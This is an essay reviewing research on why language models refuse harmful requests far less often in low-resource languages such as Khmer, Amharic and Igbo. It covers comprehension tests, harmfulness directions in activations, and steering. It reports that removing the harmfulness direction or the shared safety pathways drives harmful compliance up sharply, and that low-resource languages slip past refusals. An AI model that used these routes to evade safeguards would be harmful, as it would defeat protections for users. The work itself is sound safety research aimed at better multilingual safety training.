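In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik. To fix this in a later training stage, a developer needs to know whether the model can't read Tajik or reads it well and answers anyway, since the two problems need different data. The rates alone can't distinguish them, because Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, including nonsense.

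*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Rashad Aziz, Ikhlasul Akmal Hanif and Fajri Koto, reports a larger comparison. It covers three instruct models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The six low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1% of the archive, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

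| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |

Not every model follows this pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Only 2.2% of the Grok responses checked showed incomprehension, so this explains little of Grok's better record in Bengali and Swahili. Low-resource languages did make the models less consistent, with more prompts that a model refused on some attempts and answered on others.

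### Three explanations

A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer for any of three reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. It may not have understood the request, it may have understood the request but not recognised that it was harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused.

| Explanation | Replies to harmful prompts | Replies to harmless prompts | Internal signals |
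|---|---|---|---|
| Does not understand | Irrelevant or garbled | Equally poor | Little trace of what the prompt asks |
| Understands, does not recognise harm | Fluent and harmful | Good | Topic is readable, harmfulness is not |
| Recognises harm, does not refuse | Fluent and harmful | Good | Harmfulness is readable, refusal does not follow |

The last two look the same in the model's replies, so telling them apart requires examining its activations. The first should be visible in the replies, but refusal rates don't show it. Aziz and colleagues treat the low refusal of harmless prompts as a sign that the models still work in these languages. But their grader counts a garbled reply as a non-refusal, so a model that produced gibberish in Khmer would also show low refusal of harmless prompts.

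On the paper's four-option test of general knowledge, Qwen scored between 26% and 28% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. This gives some reason to doubt that it understands these languages. But the test may be a poor measure of comprehension. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in that language and only 1.0% of harmless ones. It could hardly separate the two so well without understanding a good deal of Swahili.

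### Reading harmfulness from activations

Aziz and colleagues looked for a harmfulness signal in each model's activations at a middle layer, recorded at the last token of a prompt. Like Hawkins and colleagues, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, but they used prompts in the ten high-resource languages instead of English alone. They scaled the result to a length of 1 to get the harmfulness direction, v.

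The harmfulness score of a new prompt x is then s(x) = h(x) · v, where h(x) is its activation. A high score means that the prompt's activation resembles those of harmful prompts in English or German. A simple classifier labels every prompt that scores above a threshold as harmful.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

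AUC = P( s(harmful) > s(harmless) )

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most of the 23 languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts, and even the lowest scores were well above chance. This is the main evidence for the third explanation, because the signal from other languages still separated the prompts.

A model can have a high AUC and still fail to refuse, because AUC doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. In an invented example, harmful prompts score 8 to 10 in English and 4 to 6 in Khmer, while harmless ones score 1 to 3 in English and −2 to 0 in Khmer. AUC is 1 in both languages, but a model that refuses only above 7 would refuse every harmful English prompt and no harmful Khmer ones. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in all three models. This shift would also fit the inconsistent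 answers that Zhang and colleagues saw, if many prompts score near the model's refusal threshold.

Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones may be easier than it sounds, though, because the harmful prompts come from collections of requests about crime and violence, while the harmless ones are ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A model that understood little Khmer beyond words like "bomb" could score well. Aziz and colleagues also got good results with prompts from two other safety benchmarks, but they again paired them with Alpaca instructions. Matched prompts, such as the templates in which Neuwinger and colleagues swapped heroin for insulin, would be a much harder test.

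### Strengthening the signal

Aziz and colleagues next changed the activations during generation. Removing the harmfulness direction in a middle layer cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. They also added the direction in increasing doses:

h(x) → h(x) + λv, with λ from 0 to 3

In Qwen2.5-7B, this restored refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages. The lower tiers needed a larger λ to reach their peak, as would be expected if the scores were shifted downward.

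The experiment shows that the model can refuse in these languages and that the direction helps trigger refusals, but not that the model had recognised the harm beforehand. In earlier work that Aziz and colleagues build on, adding a similar direction made models refuse harmless prompts as well. Adding the direction strongly enough might therefore make the model refuse a prompt it hadn't understood at all.

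A second intervention is more informative because it has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It uses a classifier built from ten high-resource directions, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. It then adds the direction to prompts classified as harmful and removes it from the rest. The figures below are averages over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | After | Harmless refused, before | After | Remaining failures that the classifier missed |
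|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 49.7% |

Refusals rose much more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, so the activations contain usable information about harm. But showing that an outside classifier can read this information is weaker evidence than showing that the model uses it. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts to Qwen, yet more than half of all harmful prompts still got no refusal after the added dose. Either the link from signal to refusal is broken in a way a stronger signal can't fix, or Qwen's Amharic is too poor for it to write a recognisable refusal.

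The absolute refusal rates are a little uncertain. When people checked 600 replies in these languages, they agreed with the automatic grader on 92.5% of them, and most of the grader's errors were replies it wrongly counted as refusals. The prompts were machine translations that stayed close to the originals when translated back into English, but nobody tested whether they sounded natural. Neither the grader's errors nor the translations seem likely to explain a fall from 85.6% to 28.8%.

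### Whether the models understand the requests

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested comprehension directly. They gave models 296 harmful requests in seven languages and asked them to summarize each request in one English sentence and label it harmful or safe. GPT-4o then judged whether the summary matched the original request.

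| Language | Understood, open models of 3–14B | Labelled harmful when understood, same models | Understood, open models of 27–31B | Understood, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2% | 67.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 93.6% | 68.7% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Hindi | 82.3% | 64.3% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 60.4% | 83.4% | 91.8% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 57.9% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
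| Lao | 27.1% | 63.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 71.7% | 60.1% | 73.5% |

The first explanation clearly matters for small open models, which identified what an Igbo request was about only one time in ten. When they understood a request, they labelled it harmful about as often as in English, so the second explanation probably matters little for them. However, the requests they understood may have been the plainest ones, and the English rate is itself low, perhaps partly because 80 of the 296 requests ask for copyrighted text. The larger models understood most requests in every language, so their failures need some other explanation.

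The small models also labelled 33.0% of all the Igbo requests harmful. They had understood only 10.0% of the requests and labelled 71.7% of those harmful, which accounts for about 7 of the 33 percentage points. For the rest of the requests they flagged, they misdescribed what the user wanted. Without harmless requests for comparison, it's unclear whether they had recognized a dangerous word or were more likely to flag anything in Igbo. In either case, an internal signal of harm doesn't require much comprehension, so a high AUC can't rule out the first explanation.

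Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B is the strongest evidence for the third explanation. The model understood 75.9% of the Swahili requests in this test but refused only 38.6% of the harmful Swahili prompts that Aziz and colleagues used. The gap is large, although the two sets of prompts differ.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the signal itself. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translated prompts and versions that native speakers had rewritten to fit the local culture. For each language they computed the same kind of difference between mean activations, r, and asked how much of the English difference it retained:

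retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. That exception fits the comprehension results. Native speakers who read the models' output reported weak understanding in most of these languages and corrupted script in Amharic. However, Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili.

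The retained share can be small even when the AUC is high. AUC measures the gap between the two groups relative to the spread of their scores, while the retained share measures it relative to the gap in English. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, which could still be a small fraction of the English gap.

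Llama's share in Amharic was −7.4%, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that separation was above chance in every language. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction and chose the layer that most affected refusals. Oppong and colleagues used only English and took their figures from layer 16 in every model. They also note that their results are correlations, and that the models split Amharic into so many tokens that the measurements may be distorted.

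### Shared pathways and English safety data

If models recognise harm in other languages and need only a stronger link to refusal, English safety data might be enough to strengthen it. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the languages use the same internal mechanisms. They looked for neurons that contribute more to refusals than to ordinary answers, then mapped links between those in neighbouring layers that fire together on harmful requests or affect one another. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. Some of the links found in Korean or Bengali also appear in English.

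When Miao and colleagues replaced the activations of these shared pathways with their average values from harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance rate outside English rose from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Replacing the activations of an equal number of random connections in Qwen3-8B left its rate at 32.3%. Refusals in other languages evidently depend on parts of the model that English refusals also use, but this doesn't explain why so many requests fail to activate those parts.

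They then trained only the weights on the English pathways, less than 1% of each model, using either English safety data alone or English data plus translations. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate across languages.

| Safety data | Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.16% | 3.87% | 5.88% | 23.39% |
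| English and other languages | 0.19% | 2.29% | 1.82% | 8.29% |

English data alone was nearly enough for Gemma, but Qwen still complied with almost a quarter of the MultiJail requests. So transfer from English is unreliable without examples in the other languages, much as it was for the larger model in the RefusEU experiment. Adding translations presumably also made the training set bigger, which could help explain the difference.

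Their analysis of the gradients suggests why transfer varies. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the English and Bengali refusal losses on the shared weights, and let α be the weight given to the Bengali data. After one small training step of size η,

change in Bengali loss ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂ + α‖g₂‖²)

The first term is the dot product, which helps Bengali only if training on the two languages changes the weights in similar directions. The second term is never negative, so Bengali examples help (for a small step) even when English ones don't. In runs on Gemma that left out one language at a time, average compliance in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, but when Bengali was omitted, compliance in Bengali fell only from 13.0% to 7.3%.

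### What a later training stage would need

If the model can't understand the language, a later training stage should begin with ordinary text and instructions in that language. Refusal examples would help little at first, because the model couldn't tell which requests they applied to. But the model may comply with more harmful requests as it learns the language, as perhaps happened with Basque, so the developer would need to add refusal examples in the same stage or soon afterwards.

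If the model understands requests but doesn't recognise harm, it needs safety data in the language itself, including harmless requests on similar subjects.

A model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse should need the least safety data. The classifier used only 64 labelled examples per language, but it acts on the model during use without changing its weights, so this doesn't show that training on 64 examples would have a lasting effect. The English-only results for Qwen3-8B suggest that some safety data may not strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. Later training on another language could also shift the model's activations, and the developer would then have to recalibrate the classifier.

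The explanations can all apply to the same model, each in different languages. Llama-3.1-8B understood 75.9% of requests in Swahili and 14.9% in Lao, so the same safety stage could work in Swahili and be wasted in Lao. A developer could roughly diagnose the problem in each language by giving the model a few hundred harmful and harmless requests in that language, asking it to summarise them in English and label them as harmful or harmless, and then having it answer them in a separate conversation.

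These recommendations are inferences from released models. Each model has one training history, mostly private, so a weak signal in Khmer could come from too little Khmer text, too little Khmer safety data, or a later stage that damaged what the model had learned. Miao and colleagues add a safety stage to such models but don't compare training orders. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares refusal directions in base, supervised and instruct versions of models, and Hawkins and colleagues measured a similar direction before and after tuning in nine languages, but both used English prompts.

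An experiment could help fill this gap by comparing safety data placed first, last and mixed in, and measuring refusals, comprehension and harmfulness scores in each language after every stage. If a language stage after safety training reduced refusals but left the comprehension and harmfulness scores unchanged, that stage would have weakened the link between those scores and refusal.
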